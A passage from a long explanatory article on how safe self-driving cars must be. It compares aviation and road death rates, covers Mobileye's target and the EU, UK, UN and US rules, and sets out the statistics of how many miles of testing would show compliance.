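The first two rows differ because an airliner covers 15 times as much ground in an hour as the car does, so its advantage per mile is 15 times its advantage per hour. The rate per mile is the relevant one for a traveller choosing between driving and flying to the same city. But it is a poor measure of a control system's reliability, because a computer that fails once in a million hours does so whether the vehicle is fast or slow.

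The comparison per trip depends on how far people drive. A 10-mile trip is short, and at 18 miles the two would be level.

Airliners do worst on deaths per vehicle hour because one accident can kill everyone on board. IATA's average of 198 deaths a year, over 34.5 million flights, comes to 5.7 deaths per million flights, or 2.4e-6 per flight hour. Koopman notes that a catastrophic car crash typically involves one or two people and an airliner crash 100 to 200.

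An individual passenger's risk does not depend on how many others are on board. IATA's "fatality risk" reflects this by weighting each accident by the share of people aboard who died. It averaged 0.12 per million flights, or 5.1e-8 per hour. The driving figure in that row is too high because it counts every road death as the death of a car occupant. In the EU, car occupants make up 44% of road deaths. Applying that share would lower the driving risk to about 1e-7 per hour, still twice the risk of flying.

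A fatal collision between two cars is one crash but involves two cars, so the rate at which cars are in fatal crashes is higher than the number of fatal crashes per mile. A company that counts how often its own cars are in fatal crashes has to compare that with how often human-driven cars are in them.

### All drivers, or sober and attentive ones

The average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Speeding accounted for 29% of American road deaths in 2024, according to Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*. ETSC reports that crashes involving drivers under the influence of alcohol or drugs caused about a third of road deaths in Slovenia in 2025.

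Suppose the same third applied in the United States, and that impaired drivers covered 2% of the miles. The rate for everyone else would be:

1.10 × (2/3) ÷ 0.98 = 0.75 deaths per 100 million miles

At 30 mph this is 2.2e-7 per hour, a third lower than the average. The figure is only an illustration, since some of those crashes would have happened with a sober driver. The same subtraction doesn't work for speeding, because nobody knows what share of all miles involves speeding, and many drunk drivers also speed.

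If driverless cars replaced a cross-section of all driving, the right comparison would be the average for all drivers, including drunk ones. A careful driver deciding whether to let the car drive should want it to beat the lower figure for careful drivers. Careful driving reduces the risk by much less than a factor of ten, so both figures are still far from 1e-9.

### What a billionth means for a very large fleet

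Vehicles in the United States travelled 3.32 trillion miles in 2025. At 30 mph that is 1.1e11 hours, or 110 billion. If every one of them could suffer a particular failure at a rate of 1e-9 per hour, the expected number of failures would be:

1.1e11 hours × 1e-9 per hour = 110 a year

For the world's large jets, the same sum gives:

7.83e7 hours × 1e-9 per hour = 0.08 a year, or one in 13 years

American vehicles run for about 1,400 times as many hours as all those jets, so the same hourly rate would produce about 1,400 times as many events. American traffic would need a rate of about 7e-13 per hour to have one event in 13 years.

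Aviation's verbal standard, that the event is not expected in the combined life of all aircraft of one type, also causes trouble when applied to cars. If a manufacturer sells a million cars of one model, and each covers 150,000 miles at 30 mph, the fleet runs for 5 billion hours. A failure at 1e-9 per hour would then happen about five times, so it would meet the numerical standard but not the verbal one. Koopman points out that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, avoids the problem by calling an event improbable when it is unlikely to happen to a given vehicle. In this example, each car's lifetime chance of the failure is 5 in a million.

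Large airliner fleets have this problem too. About 12,000 A320-family airplanes are in service. If each flies 60,000 hours in its life, a failure condition at the limit of 1e-9 per hour would be expected to occur 0.7 times across the fleet, compared with 0.06 times for a fleet of 1,000. Koopman suggests that this limit could now be 10 to 100 times too lenient if the aim is for the event never to happen to any airplane of a given type.

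The size of the road fleet is a reason to set a stricter rate for cars, but the small number of people in each crash is a reason to set a looser one. At one or two deaths each, 110 events a year from one kind of failure would kill 110 to 220 people, well under 1% of today's toll. If cars used up the whole 1e-7 systems budget, the United States would have about 11,000 catastrophic failures a year. Even at one death each, those failures would kill about 30% as many people as died on U.S. roads in 2025.

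| Rate | What it counts | Per hour | Expected per year in US traffic (1.1e11 hours) | Expected per year in the world jet fleet (7.8e7 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving, round figure | Deaths, order of magnitude only | 1e-6 | 110,000 | 78 |
| Human driving, US in 2025 | Deaths from all causes, at 30 mph | 3.3e-7 | 36,600 | 26 |
| Systems budget | All catastrophic failure conditions of one airplane together | 1e-7 | 11,000 | 8 |
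| Achieved airline safety, 2021–2025 | Fatal accidents from all causes | 7.5e-8 | 8,400 | 6 |
| Single allowance | One catastrophic failure condition | 1e-9 | 110 | 0.08 |

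## What failure rates have been demanded of self-driving cars?

The strictest well-known target for a self-driving car is one death per billion hours of driving. Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in 2017. European Union law gives a rate of one death per ten million hours, a hundred times higher, but only as an example. British law and the new United Nations rules contain no rate and instead use a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark. The United States has no federal standard yet for how well an automated car must drive.

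### Mobileye's one in a billion

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the death rate from human driving at 1e-6 per hour. They think it reasonable to assume that society will accept machine drivers only if this rate falls by three orders of magnitude, to 1e-9 per hour. They justify the target only in a footnote, citing airbag fatalities and aviation standards as the inspiration. They give no figure for airbags. For aviation, they write that 1e-9 is the probability of a wing spontaneously coming off in mid-air.

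Authorities approve wings on evidence about strength and fatigue, not on aviation's 1e-9 figure. That figure limits only one failure condition, while Mobileye's target covers every mistake by which the car could kill someone. Mobileye's target is closer in scope to aviation's 1e-7 limit for all of an airplane's systems together, and is about a hundred times stricter. It is also about 75 times lower than airlines' actual rate of fatal accidents. Aviation engineers don't agree that airliner numbers suit small vehicles. Koopman mentions that some proposed limits for air taxis carrying one or two people are closer to those for cars.

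The human baseline is also too high. The American rate is about 3.3e-7, so a car that met the target would be about 330 times as safe as human drivers. A thousandfold improvement would require a rate of 3.3e-10.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the number measures. In different places it is the probability of a death, of a fatal accident, or of an unsafe decision by the car that leads to a death. Only the last excludes crashes that other drivers cause, and it fits the rest of the paper best. A car boxed in by traffic can't prevent other cars from hitting it, so the paper requires that it never cause a crash.

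To that end they propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules based on the legal duty of care. One rule makes a car keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Planning software that obeys the rules should never cause a crash, which leaves the whole 1e-9 allowance for perception errors. The authors hope to control those errors with redundant sensors. They also want regulators to help choose the rules' parameters, such as how hard other cars are expected to brake. If the chosen values are too optimistic, a car could follow every rule and still crash.

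The best argument for the target is the size of the road fleet. If automated cars took over all American driving and were only as safe as human drivers, they would kill about 100 people a day. At 1e-9 per hour, they would kill about 110 a year. The paper has no evidence on whether the public would tolerate a number in between.

### Hardware faults and mistaken networks

The car industry already had its own target failure rate in ISO 26262, its functional safety standard. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. At level D, the strictest, the target for random hardware failures is less than 1e-8 per hour.

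That target applies to one safety goal, such as preventing the car from braking hard without a command. A car with ten level D goals could therefore have a combined rate of 1e-7, much as aviation's limits add up across failure conditions. Without a driver, engineers can no longer count on anyone to press the brake, which changes the rating for how easily a driver could prevent harm and pushes more hazards toward level D.

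A random hardware failure is a fault such as a broken connection or a corrupted memory cell. For mistakes in software, the standard prescribes a development process, as aviation does. If a car's hardware works and its code has no bugs, but its neural network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the error doesn't count toward the 1e-8. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish functional safety from what they call nominal safety, which is whether a car that is working properly makes safe decisions.

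A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases as "safety of the intended functionality". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in its guidance on the EU rules, divides them into two kinds. Either the specification is flawed, for instance because nobody thought of a particular traffic situation, or the specification is fine but the system can't carry it out, as when a sensor works poorly in certain weather. Misreading a pedestrian can be either kind. ISO 21448 doesn't set a universal failure rate, and the manufacturer has to choose an acceptance criterion and defend it.

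So a company can truthfully say that its computer meets ISO 26262's strictest target while knowing very little about how often the car's perception system is wrong.

### The European Union's one in ten million

The European Union adopted Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles in August 2022. To get type approval, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services in the same operational design domain. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

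A footnote in the regulation says that 1e-7 deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing self-driving vehicles to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that the result is just as free of unreasonable risk. The Joint Research Centre lists injuries, collisions and impact energy as alternatives. It also notes that the 1e-7 figure doesn't account for careful drivers or the latest technology, though the regulation requires manufacturers to consider both where data exist.

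The footnote's rate of 1e-7 deaths per hour is probably about twice as strict as average European driving, and it is about three times as strict as average American driving. If 1e-7 were the European average, the EU's 19,492 road deaths in 2025 would imply 195 billion vehicle hours, or about 430 hours a year per inhabitant. That looks too high, because American vehicles run for about 325 hours a year per inhabitant, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. At a more plausible 200 hours per inhabitant, the EU average would be about 2.2e-7 deaths per hour.

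The figure happens to equal aviation's budget for all of an airliner's systems, but it counts deaths, while aviation's counts catastrophic failure conditions.

Most of the regulation's driving requirements have no failure rate at all. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If another car cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever it has enough time to brake. The regulation assumes that it begins braking after 0.1 seconds, needs another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. When the gap is closing at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the time needed is:

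16.7 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 1.64 seconds

The vehicle must avoid a collision that is further off than that if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

Read literally, such a rule allows no failures, but an approval authority can stage the manoeuvre only a limited number of times, so a system that fails once in 10,000 attempts would probably pass. The residual-risk criterion is meant to cover what such tests miss. Manufacturers estimate the danger that remains in unusual situations and compare it with their threshold. Because these situations are rare, the Joint Research Centre warns against simply adding up the estimates and recommends using qualitative arguments as well.

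*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the earlier regulation in March but did not change the 1e-7 footnote. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a garage. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. An absolute requirement is easier to defend at that speed because the car can nearly always stop.

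### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

Nobody keeps statistics on careful and competent drivers. Removing impaired drivers from the American average, as in the earlier illustration, gives about 2.2e-7 deaths per hour. If that estimate is roughly right, the British standard allows about 200 times as many deaths per hour as Mobileye's target. But a court or regulator can apply the British standard, unlike a death rate, to a single event by asking whether a careful driver would have made that turn.

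In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules with nearly the same wording. An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The draft includes broad requirements, such as not causing collisions, but no quantitative ones, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

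Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in working out how well a competent driver performs. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them use crash data for a selected population of drivers, a model of how a good driver behaves, or both. Neither approach would be preferred, but manufacturers would have to explain their choice. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard with quite different death rates.

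The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026, in two votes. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted for a version under which they accept one another's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that adopted the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept one another's approvals.

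As of late 2026, the forum has adopted the regulation, but it is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. Some early reports had expected it to take effect within about a month.

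### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and none of those standards covers how well an automated system drives. The US vote in Geneva doesn't change that, because under the 1998 agreement each country starts its own process for adopting the rules and can decline with a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires American standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case relies heavily on the manufacturer's argument.

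NHTSA's administrator said in March that the agency was working toward minimum competence standards for automated driving, but Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* calls them a longer-term prospect. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* also proposes a voluntary oversight programme with independent assessments of a company's safety processes.

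Bills in Congress have taken the same approach as the UN. The SELF DRIVE Act would have manufacturers certify that a safety case shows no unreasonable risk of accidents. It would let companies deploy up to 90,000 vehicles, up from 2,500 now. A House subcommittee passed it 12 to 11 in February, as Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reports.

A separate transportation bill, introduced in May, covers driverless trucks and comes closer to a measurable criterion. It would require the manufacturer's safety case to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The Department of Transportation would have two years to turn that requirement into a standard, and would still have to decide whether to compare the truck with an average truck driver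 or a good one.

### The case for a low bar

Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known argument against waiting for very safe cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early deployment saved more lives under nearly all of these assumptions, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

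Suppose, as a simplification, that automated cars do a tenth of American driving, and that human drivers would otherwise cause 3,664 deaths a year in that tenth. Cars that are 10% safer would save 366 lives a year. Waiting ten years for cars that are 90% safer, instead of using these, would mean about 3,660 more deaths during the wait.

The much safer cars would save 3,298 lives a year, 2,932 more than the early ones. If early crashes caused a backlash that delayed the much safer cars by 15 months, the delay would cancel the gain from ten years of early deployment. If early deployment instead gave engineers experience that helped them introduce those cars 15 months sooner, the gain would double. The argument for a low bar depends much more on how early deployment affects later progress than on the lives saved by the first, slightly safer cars.

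Public opinion matters because it determines how likely a backlash is. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, gave 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk and asked whether they would accept them. Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally accepted. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about a hundred times lower than current traffic risk.

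These demands may not be a good guide to policy. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced them partly to a distrust of algorithms and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Someone who thinks they drive twice as safely as other people will see a car that is 20% safer than average as less safe than their own driving. People also have trouble telling very small probabilities apart, so the hundredfold figure is hard to take literally. But a regulator can't ignore these demands, even if they are mistaken, when the public's reaction would take the cars off the road. The Joint Research Centre lets manufacturers take the low acceptance of crashes by automated cars into account, and suggests tightening the criteria over time.

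The next table puts the proposals on one scale, based on American driving in 2025 at 30 mph and the assumption that every vehicle meets the criterion exactly.

| Criterion | Deaths per vehicle hour | US deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers in 2025 | 3.3e-7 | 36,600 |
| 10% safer than average (Kalra and Groves' early policy) | 3.0e-7 | 33,000 |
| Careful and competent driver (rough estimate) | 2.2e-7 | 25,000 |
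| Indicative figure in the EU regulation | 1e-7 | 11,000 |
| Four to five times safer (Liu, Yang and Xu) | 7e-8 to 8e-8 | 7,300 to 9,200 |
| 90% safer than average | 3.3e-8 | 3,700 |
| 100 times safer (half of Liu, Yang and Xu's respondents) | 3.3e-9 | 370 |
| Mobileye's target | 1e-9 | 110 |

The EU's figure is close to what the survey respondents would tolerate, and Mobileye's is stricter than even the hundredfold improvement. Most of the benefit would come from going from human driving to 1e-7, which would save about 25,600 lives a year. Going from 1e-7 to 1e-9 would save another 11,000. A long delay to achieve that second step would be hard to justify by the number of deaths alone.

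### What an average can hide

All of these rates count every death equally, as does positive risk balance, the criterion that automated driving should cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. A German government ethics commission adopted this criterion in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated systems, and the second aim of Britain's Act is similar.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and the law professor William Widen object to relying on net risk alone. A lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians, and that automated cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 25%, and the pedestrians never chose to use the cars.

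They also object on grounds of negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't plead that they have prevented other crashes by staying sober. Koopman and Widen see no reason why a company should be able to make that defence for its software. If a car repeatedly drives in a way that would count as negligent in a person, they want the company to fix it even when the fleet is safe on average.

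One reply is that every safety technology harms some people. American airbags in the 1990s killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, while saving thousands. If regulators had demanded that airbags leave nobody worse off, they would have had to give up the thousands of lives saved. Instead, they required better airbags. This also supports part of Koopman's position, because regulators kept the technology for its net benefit but still treated the children's deaths as a defect to correct.

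Regulators can also limit the transfer of risk directly. The EU regulation forbids manufacturers from prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside, and it requires the vehicle to obey traffic rules. A manufacturer could also set a separate maximum death rate for pedestrians. Fewer deaths occur in any one group than overall, so it takes more driving to find out whether the cars meet that group's limit.

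How much this objection matters depends on how strict the overall target is. American drivers kill roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year. If all traffic met Mobileye's target of 1e-9, there would be about 110 deaths in total, so pedestrians would be far safer even if every victim were a pedestrian. At the EU's 1e-7 there could be 11,000 deaths, enough to leave pedestrians worse off than today. A regulator who accepts the EU's figure therefore needs separate protections for pedestrians, which would hardly be necessary if 1e-9 could be enforced.

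## How much driving would show compliance by testing alone?

A company would have to drive about 90 billion miles without a death to show by driving alone that its self-driving cars meet Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, driving 90 billion miles would take over 400 years. Showing that the cars match the death rate of American drivers would take the same fleet about 16 months, also without a death.

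Aircraft makers avoid relying on testing alone by calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Nobody has comparable rates for a driving program's mistakes, so the obvious alternative is to drive the car and count them.

### The rule of three

If a car has fatal failures at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it drives n hours without one is e^(−rn). When that chance is very small, a tester who sees no fatal failures in n hours can reject a rate of r or higher.

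Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence, which means that a car with a rate of r or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) = 3.0

n = 3/r

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given limit requires 3 divided by that limit in failure-free hours. A limit of 1e-9 per hour therefore requires 3 billion hours without a failure. At 99% confidence the 3 rises to 4.6, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) show for software in general in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, it falls to 0.7.

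A 95% confidence level means that the test passes an unsafe car at most one time in 20, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If almost every car that enters the test is unsafe, many of those that pass will be unsafe too. To calculate the chance that a particular car is safe, an engineer also needs an estimate of that chance from before the test, as in Bayesian methods.

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for mistakes a system makes when nothing in it is broken, includes the same formula. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is based on how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. These collisions are much more common than deaths, so the required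 test is much shorter.

For self-driving cars, the same method requires test distances too long to drive before launch. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that a car that drives itself in limited conditions needs about as much road testing as one under constant human supervision. That amount may be feasible, but it is no longer derived from an acceptable death rate.

### When a failure does occur

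The rule of three applies only to a perfect record. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With m = rn failures expected, the chance of seeing three or fewer is:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

The formula for two or fewer omits the last term, and so on. Setting the result to 0.05 and solving for m gives the length of the test. The last two columns of the table show how likely a car is to pass if its true failure rate is half or a tenth of the limit.

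| Failures allowed | Hours needed for 95% confidence | At a limit of 1e-9 per hour | Car with half the permitted rate passes | Car with a tenth of the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/r | 3.0 billion hours | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/r | 4.7 billion hours | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/r | 6.3 billion hours | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8/r | 7.8 billion hours | 46% | 99% |

One failure lengthens the test needed for the same confidence by more than half. A US Air Force test guide by STAT T&E COE (2013) criticises a popular "three times rule" that sounds like the rule of three but allows one failure in 3/r hours, which gives only 80% confidence.

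The test that allows no failures is the shortest, but a car twice as safe as required would fail it 78% of the time. To have a fair chance of passing, a company would need a longer test or a car far safer than required.

The company also has to choose the number of allowed failures before it starts. Betschinske and colleagues warn that testers may not simply extend a failed test. Suppose a company plans for no failures, has one, and extends the test to 4.7/r hours, counting it as a pass if there isn't another. A car exactly at the limit would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise the chance more.

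### Miles and years for each target

The next table applies the formulas to three of the limits proposed for cars. It uses the American death rate for 2025, 1.10 per 100 million miles, and a speed of 30 mph.

| Limit | Deaths per hour | Hours without a death | Miles without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week | Time if three deaths occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American drivers in 2025 | 3.3e-7 | 9.1 million | 273 million | 1.3 years | 3.4 years |
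| Indicative figure in the EU regulation | 1e-7 | 30 million | 900 million | 4.3 years | 11 years |
| Mobileye's target | 1e-9 | 3 billion | 90 billion | 430 years | 1,100 years |

The formula assumes separate events, so strictly it should count fatal crashes rather than deaths. With 1.1 deaths per fatal crash, the required distance would rise from 273 million miles to 300 million. Converting hours to miles also depends on the assumed speed. At 20 mph, 3 billion hours of driving is 60 billion miles.

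Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). But they have been in at least one fatal crash, and with one such crash, showing that they match the American death rate would take about 431 million miles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a failure rate of 1e-9 per hour would take 30 billion miles of driving, a third of the figure in the table. They multiply a billion hours (1/r) by 30 mph. But a car that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of driving that long without a failure, so a clean record gives only 63% confidence that the car meets the target. Reaching 95% confidence requires three times the distance.

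Their own paper proves that 1/r is too short. A car with an accident probability of p per trial has at least a 14% chance of no accidents in 1/p trials, so testers could not reliably tell it from a car that never crashes. Adding the missing factor of three strengthens their argument that no company could prove such a low rate by accumulating miles.

### RAND's estimates for human-level driving

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It works out how far autonomous cars would have to drive to support three different claims, using human drivers' 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It does the same for injuries and crashes, using police-reported rates of 77 and 190 per 100 million miles.

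| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

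The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Estimating a rate takes longer because the tester has to wait for deaths to occur. The number of deaths varies by chance, with a typical variation equal to its square root. If x people die, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%:

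x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths

96 ÷ 1.09e-8 per mile = 8.8 billion miles

The same 100 cars would need 400 years.

Showing that the cars are better than humans is harder still when the difference is small. If the cars were 20% safer, a test of 5 billion miles would detect the difference only half the time. Driving 11 billion miles, Kalra and Paddock's figure, would raise the chance to 80%. If the cars were only 5% safer, the same 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

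A big improvement is much easier to prove. Suppose the cars were 80% safer than human drivers and the test allowed up to two deaths. By the Poisson formula, the test would take about 580 million miles, and the cars would have an 87% chance of passing. At 4 million miles a week, that would take less than three years. The billions of miles often quoted from the RAND report therefore apply to cars that are about as safe as human drivers or slightly safer.

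Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure within a few million or tens of millions of miles. But a low injury rate does not prove a low death rate, because a car could be good at avoiding minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly object to counting disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over, because they doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

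Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic, partly because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. According to NHTSA, the rate rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.15 in 2015, and it fell by about 8% between 2024 and 2025. If a company takes ten years to prove a 20% advantage over human drivers, human drivers could have caught up by then.

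### NASA's million-year test

Engineers had already met the same obstacle in aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, used the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 1e-7 per hour and argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm such low rates.

They considered a system with a 1e-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is 1e-10 per hour, ten times stricter than aviation's limit for one catastrophic failure condition. They calculated the average wait for the first failure in testing. The last column below converts their results to a failure rate of 1e-9 per hour.

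| Units on test | Average wait at 1e-10 per hour | Average wait at 1e-9 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 114,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 11,400 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 1,140 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11 years |

Fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that a company could rarely test more than ten.

Testers would also learn very little from one failure, since it might come unusually early or late. Butler and Finelli worked out a test that could distinguish their system from one that fails ten times as often, with a small risk of error either way. The test runs until three failures occur, which would take 342 years with 10,000 units. Testers could stop sooner if they accepted the system once it had run for 8.2 billion hours with fewer than three failures, but even that would take 93 years.

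Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait with reliability-growth models. Programmers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again. Failures become rarer with each repair, and a model extends the trend to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. If the trend held, nobody would have to test the final version for billions of hours.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed the first six bugs. In the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. To meet the 1e-9 limit for a ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs.

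But when a repair makes failures four times rarer, the next bug takes four times as long to find. On this trend, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The prediction assumes that a line fitted to six points continues for another 11 powers of ten, which nobody could check.

Running the test faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Butler and Finelli imagined a system that receives one input a minute and is tested at a thousand times real speed. Finding the last bug would still take 42 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers also need time to check whether each output is right.

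Developers of self-driving cars improve their software in much the same way, by finding failures on the road and correcting them. Early progress can be fast because early failures are common, but it gives little assurance about failures that occur once in a billion hours.

### What the test assumes

Every figure so far assumes that later use resembles the test. Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions for drawing conclusions from a failure-free record. The chance of failure must stay constant, the testers must notice every failure, and the program must receive the same inputs in service as in the test, with the same frequencies. They require the conditions of test and service to be "identical", though most engineers would accept similar ones.

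They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If past users never entered that combination, the software has a perfect record. A new user whose equipment occasionally sends it will see failures, even though almost every other input is the same as before.

In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Testing with a good GPS signal would not have revealed the problem, no matter how many hours it lasted.

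No road test can meet Ladkin and Littlewood's standard literally, because traffic never repeats itself exactly. A car's failure rate can vary between day and night without making the result wrong, as long as the test has the same mix of day and night driving as later use. If the mix is different, the result can be wrong. Suppose a car causes one death per billion miles on dry roads and 100 per billion miles in snow, and that 1% of driving takes place in snow. Its true average is about two deaths per billion miles, but a test without snow will give a rate of one, however long it lasts.

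Real fleets change where they drive. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, 2026) describes a study of driverless cars in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into busier areas, where the crash rate expected of human drivers on the same roads was more than 30% above the county average. A company that counted the early miles toward a claim about the later service would overstate its evidence. Any comparison with human drivers has to use crash rates for the roads where the fleet drove.

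Even when the failures being counted are deaths, someone has to decide which deaths count. An Arizona news article, *Data* (2026), describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist, who died. This death counts if the test compares all deaths with the national death rate. It may not count if the limit covers only deaths caused by the car's own decisions, as Mobileye's seems to, but then the human benchmark has to exclude similar deaths too.

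### Software updates

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of planning code means starting the whole test again, because the change could have introduced a new failure. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) also warns that every software update may invalidate earlier experience.

If the count did restart, a company that updates often could prove very little. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles at 4 million miles a week. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would show only that the version's death rate was below 17 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the American average.

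Combining the versions gives a longer record, but it measures their average safety, which may differ from that of the version now on the road. If the latest version were ten times as dangerous as a human driver, there would still be about a 15% chance of no deaths during its month of driving. The A320 update that left flight computers open to corrupted data shows that a new version can be worse than the old one, even under aviation's strict development rules.

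Jang (2026) faced this problem in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, which examines how insurers should price coverage for driverless cars. Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in risk. The data covered 648 Waymo crashes in about 116 million miles, but more than 90% of the miles came from three metropolitan areas, and within each area they were spread over many software versions. Even with the versions combined, Jang's estimate of a city's crash rate gave only 12% to 46% of the weight to that city's own record and the rest to data from the other cities.

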